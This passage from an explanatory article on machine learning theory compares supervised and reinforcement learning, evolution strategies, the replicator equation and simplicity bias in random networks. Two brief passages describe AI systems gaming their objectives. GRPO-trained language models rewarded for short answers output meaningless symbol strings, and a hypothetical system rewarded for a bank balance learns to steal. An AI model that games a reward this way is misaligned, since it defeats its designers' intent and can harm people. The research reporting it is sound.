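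Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared supervised training with reinforcement learning in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* and noticed that earlier studies had given the two methods different amounts of data. Their reinforcement learning run, which used GRPO, produced eight answers for each mathematics question, while the usual supervised set had one. GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on twelve tests outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised training on one correct answer per question did about as well on mathematics but worse on those twelve tests. It caught up when the supervised set was expanded to match all the answers GRPO had used, 39,623 correct and 98,641 incorrect. It did better than GRPO when the answers came from a mixture of sources.

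Here, too, the best supervised data depended on reinforcement learning, because 90 per cent of the winning mixture came from the GRPO-trained model. On another base model, Qwen3-8B, the best mixture only matched reinforcement learning (42.6 against 42.5), while training on answers from a larger outside model gave 39.7. Some of the original gap may also have come from answer format. One supervised model scored 1.1 per cent on a test with ten options per question, where guessing would give about 10 per cent, which suggests that it often failed to give its answer in the expected form.

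These studies don't support the idea that labels can only produce memorisation. Reinforcement learning has an advantage when the supervised data are narrow, partly because it produces varied answers without anyone designing them. GRPO also drops questions that are currently too easy or too hard, because all the answers in such a question's group get the same score. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the supervised data to close the gap for models that handle both images and text.

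### Why it usually forgets less

The evidence on forgetting is more consistent. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and tested them on unrelated skills. The models trained with GRPO kept their old skills almost intact as they improved at the new one. Supervised models reached similar scores on the new task but lost much more of their earlier ability.

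Suppose that actions 1 and 2 are right and earn a reward, while action 3 is wrong. The network starts with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If a trainer happens to label the example "action 2", the update changes the scores by (−1/2, 3/4, −1/4), which makes action 1, the more probable right answer, less likely. The average reward update is (1/8, 1/16, −3/16), which raises the scores of both right answers. If training follows this update until the network is right 99 per cent of the time, the probabilities are about 0.85, 0.14 and 0.01. Training on the label instead sends the probability of action 2 towards 1, because the network also learns the trainer's choice between two equally good answers.

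Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with a small network that had to answer with any even digit when shown an even digit, and any odd digit when shown an odd one. They used the KL divergence, Σ p₀(y) × log(p₀(y)/p(y)), to measure how far each trained network had moved from the original, where p₀(y) is the original network's probability for answer y and p(y) is the trained network's. This divergence, measured on the new task, accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. In the language models it accounted for 71 per cent.

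They also worked out which labels would give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible change. Supervised training on those labels forgot even less than reinforcement learning did. So the forgetting was caused by the answers the network learned from, not by the use of labels.

Negative updates had little effect on forgetting. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. Another method used negative examples but took its answers from an outside source, and it caused about as much forgetting as supervised training. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the perfect solution closest to the starting model. In the three-action example, that would be (2/3, 1/3, 0). The plain update drifts further towards the favourite action, but it still stays much closer to the start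 than training on the label "action 2" does.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reports a related result for a simple classifier. Fitting the stylistic preferences in the labels can shift the boundary between classes and make earlier predictions worse, even when every label is correct. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* cites work in which models forgot less when trainers drew fresh data from the current model at each pass.

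Models can also forget during reinforcement learning. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) studies models that lose the ability to answer questions they mastered earlier in the same run, and returns those questions to training for review.

### Does either signal state a concept?

Neither a label nor a reward contains information about why an action was right. By the chain rule, every update combines how much each output score should rise or fall with how each score depends on the weights. The label or reward affects only how much the scores should rise or fall. For one choice among three actions, it supplies three numbers, such as 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3 when action 1 is right. How each score depends on the weights is determined entirely by the current network.

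In the Sokoban experiment, the label "Up" fitted two rules, "write Up" and "write whatever word the prompt uses for up", and a reward for writing "Up" would have fitted both too. The random words ruled out the first rule, much as the fourth example in the table of shapes ruled out "red". A set of examples can narrow down the rule, but no single label or reward specifies it.

Rewards can be ambiguous in the same way. *A Surprising Development* describes a hypothetical system that learns which actions increase the money in a bank account. If theft increases the balance, the system will learn to steal. It will still have generalised correctly from its data, because stolen money raises the balance just as honest earnings do.

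Anthropic's dataset of refusals with ethical reasons reduced misbehaviour far more than refusals alone. A written explanation can convey a concept to a human reader, but the training update only makes each word of it more likely in its context, and what else changes depends on the network. Ren and colleagues trained several models on the same worked solutions to an arithmetic game, which were full of backtracking and checking. Qwen3-14B's score on a mathematics competition rose from 14.7 to 41.7 per cent, while InternLM2.5-20B, a weaker model despite its larger size, went from 1.7 to 2.3 per cent.

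## Is gradient descent a kind of natural selection?

Gradient descent isn't natural selection in the strict sense, though the mathematics of the two is closely related. Natural selection needs a population of variants that differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and some way for the successful ones to pass on their traits. Gradient descent adjusts a single network, with no rival networks to discard. Backpropagation computes which small change would reduce the loss, and the update makes that change.

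Backpropagation gives the software all the slopes at once, so gradient descent changes the network without trying out different small steps. A plant breeder who worked this way would examine a single plant, calculate the ideal offspring and turn the plant into it. One could still call this selection by counting every possible small step as a variant and saying that gradient descent picks the best, but that would stretch the definition.

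### Rewards and the replicator equation

Reinforcement learning looks more like selection, because the network produces a variety of answers and the successful ones become more likely. Biologists model selection with the replicator equation:

rate of change of pᵢ = pᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

Here pᵢ is type i's share of the population, rᵢ is its fitness, and r̄ is the population's average fitness. Types with above-average fitness grow and those with below-average fitness shrink. For a network that chooses among actions, pᵢ is the probability of action i and rᵢ is its reward.

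The policy gradient leads to exactly this equation if the trainer uses the *natural* gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the scores behind them. Let F be the operation that turns a list of numbers v₁, v₂, … into pᵢ × (vᵢ − v̄), where v̄ is their average weighted by the probabilities. If the scores change at rates v, the softmax function makes the probabilities change at rates F(v). The natural gradient cancels one application of F:

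1. The ordinary gradient of the average reward, with respect to the scores, is F(r).
2. The natural gradient is F⁻¹(F(r)) = r, so each score rises at a rate equal to its action's reward.
3. The probabilities therefore change at rates F(r), which is pᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄) for action i.

(Strictly, F⁻¹ recovers r only up to a constant added to every score, but such a constant doesn't affect the probabilities.)

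*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) includes a version of this derivation and describes the ordinary policy gradient as a "warped" replicator equation. Under the ordinary gradient, the probabilities change at rates F(F(r)), and rare actions grow much more slowly. Suppose a network takes the right action with probability 0.01, and gets a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for any other. That probability rises at a rate of 0.0099 under the replicator equation but only about 0.0002 under the ordinary gradient, which is fifty times slower. The replicator equation also preserves the ratio between equally good actions, whereas the ordinary gradient favours the more common one, as in the earlier example with two right actions.

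The policy gradient is easy to confuse with the replicator equation. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the ordinary policy gradient in a simple game as share × (payoff − average payoff). This has the same form as the replicator equation, but it gives the change in the scores rather than the shares.

The exact result also requires tiny steps, true average rewards rather than estimates from a few noisy samples, and a separate adjustable score for every action. In a real network the actions share weights, so raising the score of one answer also affects other answers, including answers to other questions. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) compromises by using the natural gradient for the softmax step and the ordinary gradient for the network that computes the scores. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) cites a 1997 theorem by Börgers and Sarin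 showing that another simple learning rule approaches the replicator equation as its steps shrink towards zero.

The replicator equation contains no mutation, so a type with a share of zero stays at zero, like an answer the network never produces. The population here consists of one network's possible answers, so the equation doesn't describe competition between networks.

### Mutating a whole network

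Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a procedure that does select among networks. It repeatedly adds a small random number to each weight and keeps the mutated network only if its loss is no higher than before. They proved that, for very small mutations, the average of many such runs follows gradient descent with steps of a fixed length, however steep the slope. If the procedure also accepts some harmful mutations, with a probability that falls exponentially as the harm increases, the average follows ordinary gradient descent.

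This works because whether a tiny mutation helps depends only on its component along the slope. In every other direction, accepted mutations are equally likely to go either way, so they cancel out on average. Along the slope, the procedure accepts only the half that go downhill. If the random numbers have standard deviation σ, the average downhill movement per attempt is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ.

Whitelam and colleagues checked the result on a network with 90 weights and a deeper one with 7,489, both trained to reproduce a sine curve. Individual runs strayed from the path of gradient descent, but the average over 1,000 runs of the small network, or 100 of the deep one, stayed close to it. But the method is slow. A mutation of 7,489 weights has a typical length of about 87σ, of which only 0.4σ is downhill on average. With a billion weights, the length is about 32,000σ and the downhill part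 is still 0.4σ. Backpropagation computes the downhill direction directly, so it avoids the sideways movement.

The proof assumes that there is one network at a time and that its loss depends only on its weights, with no noise from random batches. It doesn't cover populations whose members interact, or mutations that change how the neurons are connected. With larger mutations, the procedure can still learn, but it no longer follows gradient descent.

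An average can also hide what the individual runs do. In the two-weight network f(x) = w₂·w₁·x from the first section, gradient descent is stuck if both weights start at exactly zero. Any small mutation that gives the two weights the same sign lowers the loss. About half the runs will end with two positive weights and half with two negative ones, and all will solve the task. The average weights across runs stay at zero, as they do under gradient descent, but a network with those weights outputs zero for every input.

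### Training the same models both ways

The earliest evolution strategies, in the 1960s, compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better. The version that researchers now use on language models makes N copies of the network, adds different random noise to the weights of each copy, and scores them all. It then moves the parent:

new weights = old weights + step size × average of (zᵢ × noiseᵢ)

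where zᵢ is copy i's reward, normalised across the population as GRPO normalises rewards across a group of answers. The trainer discards all the copies and makes new ones from the updated parent. The method descends from "natural evolution strategies", which Jaćimović (2022), in *Natural Gradient in Evolutionary Games*, connects to the replicator equation. He shows that when a population's traits follow a bell curve, the replicator equation is natural-gradient ascent on average fitness.

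*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied this to language models with up to 8 billion weights, using only 30 copies per step. The models were trained on Countdown, a task of combining given numbers to reach a target. Evolution strategies beat the reinforcement learning methods PPO and GRPO on all seven models. The smallest model, with half a billion weights, improved from 0.1 to 14.4 per cent accuracy, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 0.5 per cent. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak model rarely produces a good answer to reinforce, whereas changing its weights may produce a better model.

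They also rewarded a model for short answers. With little or no penalty for moving away from the original model, models trained with GRPO sometimes answered with short strings of meaningless symbols. Models trained with evolution strategies never did, even without a penalty. The researchers think this is because evolution strategies improve the average score of a neighbourhood of weights, and few of a cheating network's neighbours will also score well. They haven't tested this directly.

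Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) got different results in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. GRPO scored higher than evolution strategies in seven of their eight comparisons, usually by a few points. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model reached 53.0 per cent with evolution strategies and 56.4 with GRPO. Qiu and colleagues had reported 37.3 and 14.8 for the same model. GRPO's score differs far more between the two studies than the evolution strategies score does, so much of the disagreement may come from how each team set up GRPO. Abdi and colleagues also found that the model trained with evolution strategies kept getting worse at an older task long after it had stopped improving at the new one, with a final loss of about 10 per cent.

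Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on four tasks in turn and compared the resulting weights:

| | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown accuracy (20.5% before training) | 75.1% | 74.5% |
| Distance the weights moved on Countdown | 87.3 | 1.0 |
| Weights that barely changed on Countdown | 3.8% | 88.0% |
| General knowledge after all four tasks (77.5% before) | 73.8% | 78.3% |
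| Following instructions after all four tasks (79.7% before) | 81.9% | 78.4% |

The two methods moved the weights in almost unrelated directions. But when the researchers mixed the two final networks in various proportions, accuracy didn't collapse anywhere in between, so these were not two isolated solutions. Most of the movement under evolution strategies was a random walk. If no direction mattered at all, the squared distance after T steps would be

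(step size)² × T × number of weights / N

With a step size of 0.00075, 4 billion weights and 30 copies, the formula gives a distance of 86.6 after 100 steps and 173.2 after 400. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. Biologists call a similar process genetic drift, in which traits change by chance because selection doesn't act on them. Hoy and colleagues note that other researchers have seen similar random walks in the evolution of an influenza virus.

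Most of the change was irrelevant to the task, though it may have damaged other abilities. The large distance therefore doesn't show that the evolved network learned a different concept of arithmetic.

Modern evolution strategies don't depend on finding better offspring either. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) found that during much of training all 30 copies scored worse than the parent, yet the parent kept improving. Suppose a network has one weight, whose best value is 1, and the loss is the squared distance from that value. The parent is at 0.9, with a loss of 0.01. Copies at 1.9 and −0.1 have losses of 0.81 and 1.21. Both are worse than the parent, but the copy at 1.9 is the better of the two, so the parent should move up. A small step to 0.95 cuts its loss to 0.0025. A rule that kept only the fittest network would have left the parent at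 0.9.

Dailey and colleagues also tried taking a small step towards the best copy out of 30. The model improved, but less than with the weighted average. The copies mainly serve to measure the slope, so the method resembles a noisy version of gradient descent, despite its name. The same pattern appeared in a small image classifier that started from random weights, so it doesn't depend on pre-training.

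Even pre-training is possible without gradients. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports using an evolutionary method to train a small language model to predict text one character at a time. Large populations were essential, and a population of two did much worse on the same data.

In *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training*, Vegesna and Dahal (2025) used selection more literally, but on activations instead of weights. For each training image, they generated 240 candidate patterns of activity inside an untrained network and kept the 20 that led to the best classification. They bred new candidates by averaging two parents and adding noise, for up to 300 generations per layer. They then trained a network by gradient descent to reproduce the winning patterns. On a test with 100 kinds of object, the network classified 61.6 per cent of new images correctly, against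 62.3 per cent for ordinary SGD. With extra training images made by cropping and flipping the originals, the scores were 69.2 and 71.8 per cent.

The SGD network's activations had almost no similarity to the evolved patterns. So two networks can classify about equally well with different internal representations, as the toy networks A and B did earlier. But the comparison matches neurons by position, so two networks that hold the same information in different neurons would also look dissimilar.

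### Learning from the prompt

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the machine-learning researcher Buckman proposes that gradient descent corresponds to human evolution, which compressed the experience of countless ancestors into DNA, and that in-context learning corresponds to human learning. People usually compare training a network with a person learning, and are then puzzled by the differences. Pre-training uses far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and fine-tuning on one skill can wreck another, while people can pick up a skill from an explanation or a few examples.

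In-context learning means a model picks up a task from its prompt, without any change to its weights. Suppose a user writes "a dax is anything small or red" and asks whether a large red ball is a dax. A capable model will answer yes, although this use of the word did not appear in its training data. Each new token depends on all the text so far, so the definition changes the activations that lead to the answer. When the conversation ends, the definition is lost unless someone supplies it again.

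This is the clearest case of teaching a network a concept in words. The network computes f(c, x; θ), where c is the definition, x is the question and θ is the weights. Training fixed θ, so each definition gives a function of x alone, and a different definition gives a different function. The user has picked out a new function by describing it, with no labelled examples and no search. As Fodor would point out, the model must already be able to represent "small", "red" and "or".

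Training also affects what a model can learn from a prompt. The Sokoban models described earlier followed new names for the moves only if the names had varied during training.

Buckman doesn't claim his analogy is perfect, and he expects something better to replace it eventually. He points out that language models already have more parameters than human DNA could account for. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which amount to less than a gigabyte, while a model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. A model is also far more capable at the start of a conversation than a baby is at birth. He suggests training may put more information into the weights than evolution put into DNA.

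### Genomes and brains

A common objection to comparing gradient descent with evolution is that they change different things. Evolution changes genomes, which influence how a brain grows and what it finds rewarding, and the brain then learns much of what it knows from experience. For example, people come to want ice cream by eating it and enjoying it, not by inheriting a liking for ice cream specifically. Gradient descent changes the weights that produce a network's behaviour, so a trainer has more direct control over the network than evolution had over human minds.

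That control is still limited because the effect of each update also depends on the network's existing weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward often comes from another trained network, which predicts what people would prefer.

Buckman's point about babies strengthens the objection. A newborn speaks no language, but a language model may begin every conversation already fluent in French. Gradient descent gives the model both abilities that people inherit through evolution, such as learning from a few examples, and abilities that people have to learn for themselves. A mother who learns French doesn't pass it on in her DNA, but when a model finds a good answer during reinforcement learning, gradient descent updates the weights that all its later conversations start from.

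## Would random guessing find the same functions as gradient descent?

In small networks, random guessing often favours the same functions as gradient descent, but tends to make more mistakes on new inputs when there are few training examples. Researchers make this comparison using a procedure called guess-and-check, which redraws all the weights at random until the network gets every training example right.

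Guess-and-check is the most literal form of the selection view, because it only keeps or discards networks and never improves them. If the networks it keeps generalised as well as trained ones, gradient descent would mainly be a faster way to reach functions that random weights already tend to produce. Researchers have more often credited gradient descent itself for good generalisation. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, describes the common belief that gradient-based training has an implicit bias towards solutions that generalise well, even when the trainer adds nothing to the loss to encourage them.

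### Twenty-seven settings

Take a single unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0, and 0 otherwise. Each of w₁, w₂ and b can be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 27 settings. There are 16 ways to assign outputs to the four possible inputs, but the settings don't divide evenly among them:

| Function | Settings that compute it |
|---|---|
| always 0 | 12 |
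| always 1 | 4 |
| 11 others, including AND, OR and "x₁" | 1 each |
| XOR, XNOR and NAND | 0 |

XOR is the earlier concept "exactly one input is on". Both XOR and its opposite, XNOR, need a middle layer. NAND ("not both") is missing only because the weights are so coarsely spaced. The unit would compute it with w₁ = w₂ = −1 and b = 1.5.

"Always 0" is common because the sum never rises above zero in many settings. When b is −1, the sum is positive only if both weights are 1 and both inputs are on, so eight of the nine settings with that b give "always 0". When b is 0, the four settings without a positive weight also give "always 0".

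Now suppose there are two training examples. The input 00 should give 0, and so should 10, where the first digit is x₁. Fifteen settings fit:

| Function | Output for 01 | Output for 11 | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| AND | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ but not x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The examples allow every combination of outputs for the other two inputs, 01 and 11, yet guess-and-check ends with "always 0" in 12 cases out of 15. The data ruled out some functions, and the architecture determined how likely guess-and-check was to find each of the rest. Whether this bias helps depends on the task. If the trainer wanted AND, guess-and-check would find it in only 1 case out of 15.

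### Simplicity bias

The parameter-function map assigns a function to each setting of a network's weights. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied this map in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two middle layers of 40 neurons and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs can take 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can compute almost all of them. They sampled up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared.

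The frequencies closely followed a formula in which the r-th most common function has probability 1/(88.7 × r). By that formula, the most common function comes up in about 1.1 per cent of draws. If all the functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 in 10³⁹.

The common functions were also simple, in the sense that a compression program could shorten the list of their 128 outputs. This tendency is called simplicity bias. Valle Pérez and colleagues connect it to a result from information theory:

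P(f) ≤ 2^(c − a × K(f))

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights compute f, K(f) is roughly the length of the shortest description of f, and a and c are constants. Each extra unit of complexity lowers the maximum probability by a factor of 2ᵃ. The formula sets only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that a network favours simple functions. The evidence for that comes from the experiments.

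*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) explains why such a bias would help a network generalise. If random weights compute the right function with probability p, guess-and-check finds it after 1/p guesses on average. In effect, it chooses from about 1/p candidates, however many functions the network could compute.

We can calculate how many examples guess-and-check needs. Suppose a fraction p of all random settings produce the right function, and a function counts as bad if it is wrong on more than 10 per cent of inputs. A bad function gets n random examples right with probability below 0.9ⁿ, while at least a fraction p of settings fit the examples, because the right function always does. Guess-and-check therefore ends with a bad function with probability at most 0.9ⁿ/p. If p is one in a million, 175 examples bring this below 1 per cent. If all 2¹²⁸ functions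 were equally likely, the same formula would require 886 examples, although there are only 128 different inputs. More generally, n examples can guarantee an error rate of roughly ln(1/p)/n.

This helps only if random weights favour the right function. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that trained networks made more errors as the target function became more complex, and did not generalise well when the target was random. The researchers expect real-world tasks to have simple structure. To apply their theory to trained networks, they also had to assume that SGD samples almost evenly from the weight settings that fit the data.

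### How often SGD finds each function

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They trained a network with two middle layers of 1,024 neurons to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images, and repeated the training a million times from different random weights. They then recorded each network's answers on 100 new images and counted every distinct list of answers as a different function. There are about 10³⁰ possible lists.

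Guess-and-check would never have finished with 10,000 images, so the researchers estimated its results with a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that exactly matches random networks whose layers are infinitely wide.

| | SGD | Random sampling (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on the new images | 1.88% | 1.61% |
| Share of results among the 913 functions that both methods found | 97.70% | 99.96% |

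The same few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of the results for each method. Only about one in 10²⁵ of the possible lists has three errors or fewer, so both methods strongly favour accurate functions. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the bias lies mainly in the parameter-function map and that SGD adds smaller, "second order" effects.

Those effects can still matter in practice. With Adam, a common variant of SGD, and a different loss, the error rose from 1.13 to 2.67 per cent when the researchers increased the batch size from 32 to 512. Their claim is about why large networks generalise at all, which they treat as a separate question from how to improve a network that already generalises.

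The two methods matched less closely when the training data was noisy. When Mingard and colleagues randomised 20 per cent of the training labels, SGD's average error was 13.4 per cent, against 5.8 per cent for random sampling. Only 24.3 per cent of SGD's results were functions that both methods found. They think noisy labels weaken the bias towards a few functions, so other influences on SGD have more effect.

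### Running guess-and-check

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, sampled real networks instead of relying on the infinite-width approximation. They reported that guess-and-check generalised about as well as SGD among networks with similar losses. They proposed the volume hypothesis, according to which the weight settings that fit the training data and generalise well take up far more space than those that fit it but don't generalise well. SGD would then find good solutions mainly because there are so many of them.

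Some researchers have measured the space around individual solutions instead. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) compares ordinary trained networks with "poisoned" ones, which were also trained on wrongly labelled examples. If poisoned solutions occupy much smaller regions, the volume hypothesis would explain why normal training never ends in one. The paper adds that gradient descent has biases of its own that favour generalisation.

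Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the guess-and-check comparison and found that the earlier study had put SGD at a disadvantage by starting it from weights that were too large, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The scale of the weights makes no difference to guess-and-check because the networks used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In such a network, multiplying every weight in a layer by ten makes the output scores ten times larger but leaves the predicted class the same.

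The size of the weights makes a large difference to gradient descent. With two classes, the loss on an example is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the score of the right class minus the score of the wrong one. The slope of this loss has size 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is 0.27 when m is 1 but only 0.00005 when m is 10. With large weights, m becomes large soon after the network gets the training examples right, so the gradient almost vanishes. Training then nearly stops while the boundary between the classes is still close to some of the examples.

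Peleg and Hein generated 2,000 networks with SGD and 2,000 with guess-and-check, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent on new images and guess-and-check 82.8 per cent. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 per cent and guess-and-check stayed about the same. They also ran SGD on networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fitted every training example, but further training almost always improved their accuracy on new images. This is direct evidence that, with so little data, gradient descent does more than pick at random among the networks that fit the training examples.

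Peleg and Hein then varied the width and depth of the networks. Wider networks did better with SGD, but width made little difference to guess-and-check, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Deeper networks did worse with guess-and-check and worse or no better with SGD, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture.

These results come from two-class problems with at most 32 training images, because guess-and-check quickly requires too much computation as images are added. A program that labelled 32 images by tossing a coin would get them all right about once in 4.3 billion attempts, and each further image would double that number.

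### Architectures that favour complex functions

Not every neural network has a simplicity bias. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave untrained networks random weights and plotted their outputs over a grid of inputs. They measured complexity in several ways, including how rapidly the output varied across the grid and how well it compressed.

ReLU networks almost always computed simple, slowly varying functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. Networks that used a sine or tanh function computed much more complex functions as the depth or the weights increased. Two standard components, layer normalisation (which rescales the activity in each layer) and residual connections (which let a layer's input bypass it), made the functions simpler. The width of a network did not affect how complex its function was.

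Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for slowly varying functions. With random weights, its outputs looked like noise. Gradient descent could train it, but the trained network was practically useless on new inputs. They report that they could reproduce Chiang and colleagues' findings with a different loss but not with this architecture.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), a later study by Mingard and others, supports the same link. According to a summary by Pakman and colleagues, a function's probability under random weights can fall roughly exponentially as its complexity rises. Settings that make random networks more chaotic weaken this bias towards simple functions, and the networks then generalise worse.

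But a preference for simple functions can also be wrong for a task. In one of Teney and colleagues' tasks, the network had to add several whole numbers, divide the sum by M, and judge whether the remainder was in the lower half of its range. The smaller M is, the more often the answer changes as the sum rises. ReLU networks solved the version with M = 10. With M = 7 or 4, they could fit the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions after being tuned to favour more complex functions.

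In another task, the label matched both a handwritten digit and a coloured band beside it. Networks with a strong simplicity bias relied on the colour, although the researchers wanted them to use the digit.

Language models use many of these components. Teney and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early language model, random weights and found that it produced fairly simple, repetitive sequences. This shows a bias in the untrained model, but it doesn't show which function training on billions of words would reach.

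### A proof for wide and deep networks

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that guess-and-check can do worse than gradient descent. They studied matrix factorisation, in which the network learns a table of numbers as the product of several tables of weights. The network has to recover the whole table from only certain weighted sums of its entries.

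Missing numbers in a table can be recovered only if the table has some structure, such as rank one, where every row is a multiple of the same row. Suppose the first row is 1 and 2, and the second row is 3 and a missing number. The missing number must be 6 if the table has rank one, but otherwise it could be anything.

As the network gets wider, random weights produce tables whose entries behave like independent draws from a bell curve, so the known entries don't help predict the missing ones. Alexander and colleagues prove that guess-and-check eventually does no better than drawing the weights once and ignoring the data. Gradient descent from small starting weights still recovers the table, as an earlier theorem shows for a two-layer case.

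Depth has the opposite effect. The product of many random tables is very likely to be close to rank one. If the true table has rank one, almost every guess that fits the data also gets the missing numbers nearly right, and the probability of failure shrinks in inverse proportion to depth. In experiments with 5 × 5 tables and 15 measurements, guess-and-check got worse with width and better with depth, as the theory predicts.

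The proofs need strong assumptions. The result on width excludes ReLU, and the result on depth covers only linear networks with a normalised choice of random weights. Peleg and Hein found that depth made guessing worse in image networks, so depth does not have the same effect in every network. A likely reason is that depth moves different architectures towards different functions, and in matrix factorisation it happens to move the network towards the right answer.

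### More training data

Pakman and colleagues noticed that the conflicting studies used very different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images. Yang and colleagues (2026), who used much larger training sets, found that in many models the most common networks with low training loss did at least as well on new data as networks trained by carefully tuned SGD. In one example, the advantage over SGD disappeared when the network was wide enough.

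To test the range in between, Pakman and colleagues used 30, 300 and 600 images from ten classes. Their networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. They couldn't find enough networks that fit the training images by plain guessing, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm from physics. It flips a few weights at a time and records the network's accuracy on training and test images. Each visit to a pair of accuracies adds a penalty that makes the algorithm less likely to return to that pair. Once it visits all the pairs about equally often, the penalties show how many networks have each pair.

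Gradient descent's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew, across three architectures and two sets of images. Mingard and colleagues, using their approximation, had similarly found that SGD and random sampling agreed more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. This similarity makes the earlier results easier to reconcile, though 600 images is still a small data set, and real networks don't restrict their weights to two values.

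Pakman and colleagues also question whether volume is the right explanation. Whether a solution generalises well depends on the true labels of new inputs, which aren't part of the network or its training data. They think that when the task is simple, good solutions have a large volume because of simplicity bias.

In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) prove a result that covers much larger networks. They choose the weights of a ReLU network of width W and depth D uniformly at random from all the settings that fit the data, and assume that a smaller network, of width w, could also fit the data. The large network can contain a copy of the small one. In each layer, only the connections into the copy's w neurons need suitable values, which is about w × W × D weights in total. The connections into the other neurons can take almost any values, as long as those neurons don't affect the copy.

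If getting each of the necessary weights close enough to its required value reduces the volume by a factor of q, then p is about q^(−wWD). The earlier estimate of the error, ln(1/p)/n, becomes

w × W × D × ln q / n

Madhow and Wang's guarantee has this form, and ln q grows roughly in proportion to the small network's depth. For example, a network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons has about 9 million weights, but copying a network ten neurons wide involves only about 100,000 of them.

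The guarantee weakens as the width W increases, so it doesn't contradict Alexander and colleagues, who increased the width while keeping the amount of data fixed. Madhow and Wang also allow for some wrong labels, but if a fixed fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the error bound is of order W × ε. For a network 1,000 neurons wide, the bound is informative only if far fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong. Madhow and Wang add that nobody could run such a random learner in practice.

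### How gradient descent gets there

The experiments are evidence about which functions small networks favour on small data sets, but they don't show that gradient descent finds those functions by a process like random guessing.

Suppose w₁, w₂ and b in the two-input unit start anywhere between −1 and 1. Guess-and-check then ends with "always 0" in 72 per cent of cases. Gradient descent needs a smooth threshold in place of the sharp one during training, so that the loss has a slope. On the same two examples, gradient descent lowers b and w₁ at every step but never changes w₂, because x₂ is 0 in both. With enough training, b and w₁ fall low enough to outweigh any starting value of w₂, so every run ends with "always 0". If training stops as soon as both examples are right, some runs will end with other functions. Both methods favour "always 0", but guess-and-check does so because many settings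 compute it, while gradient descent does so because both examples push the weights in that direction.

Mingard and colleagues offer an informal argument for why the two methods often agree. If some functions take up vastly more of parameter space than others, training will probably reach them from many more starting points. They compare this with the evolution of RNA molecules, which tends to find first the shapes that random sequences produce most often. They point out that the argument works only if the differences in volume are large enough to outweigh everything else that affects SGD, and that noisy labels can make them too small.

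These comparisons also measure only networks' outputs. Mingard and colleagues counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same answers on 100 images, even if they would differ on other images. Networks A and B in the earlier example would also count as one function, despite their different middle layers. So even a perfect match between guessing and training would not show what gradient descent builds inside the network or how much of it was there at the start.

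## Are the useful parts already present in the random network?

A random network probably contains simple detectors, such as ones for edges, but not a working dog detector. Training can recombine the features that the random weights compute, or it can reshape them into new ones. Which happens depends largely on the scale of the starting weights and of the network's output.

People often conflate three claims when they discuss this question. The first is that a random network contains a small subnetwork that would train well on its own. The second is that it contains subnetworks that perform well without any training. The third is that training only recombines features that were fixed at the start. Experiments support the first two claims, but neither describes what gradient descent does to the whole network. The third does describe this, but it holds only under certain conditions.

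### Subnetworks that train well alone

Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis after experiments with a simple recipe:

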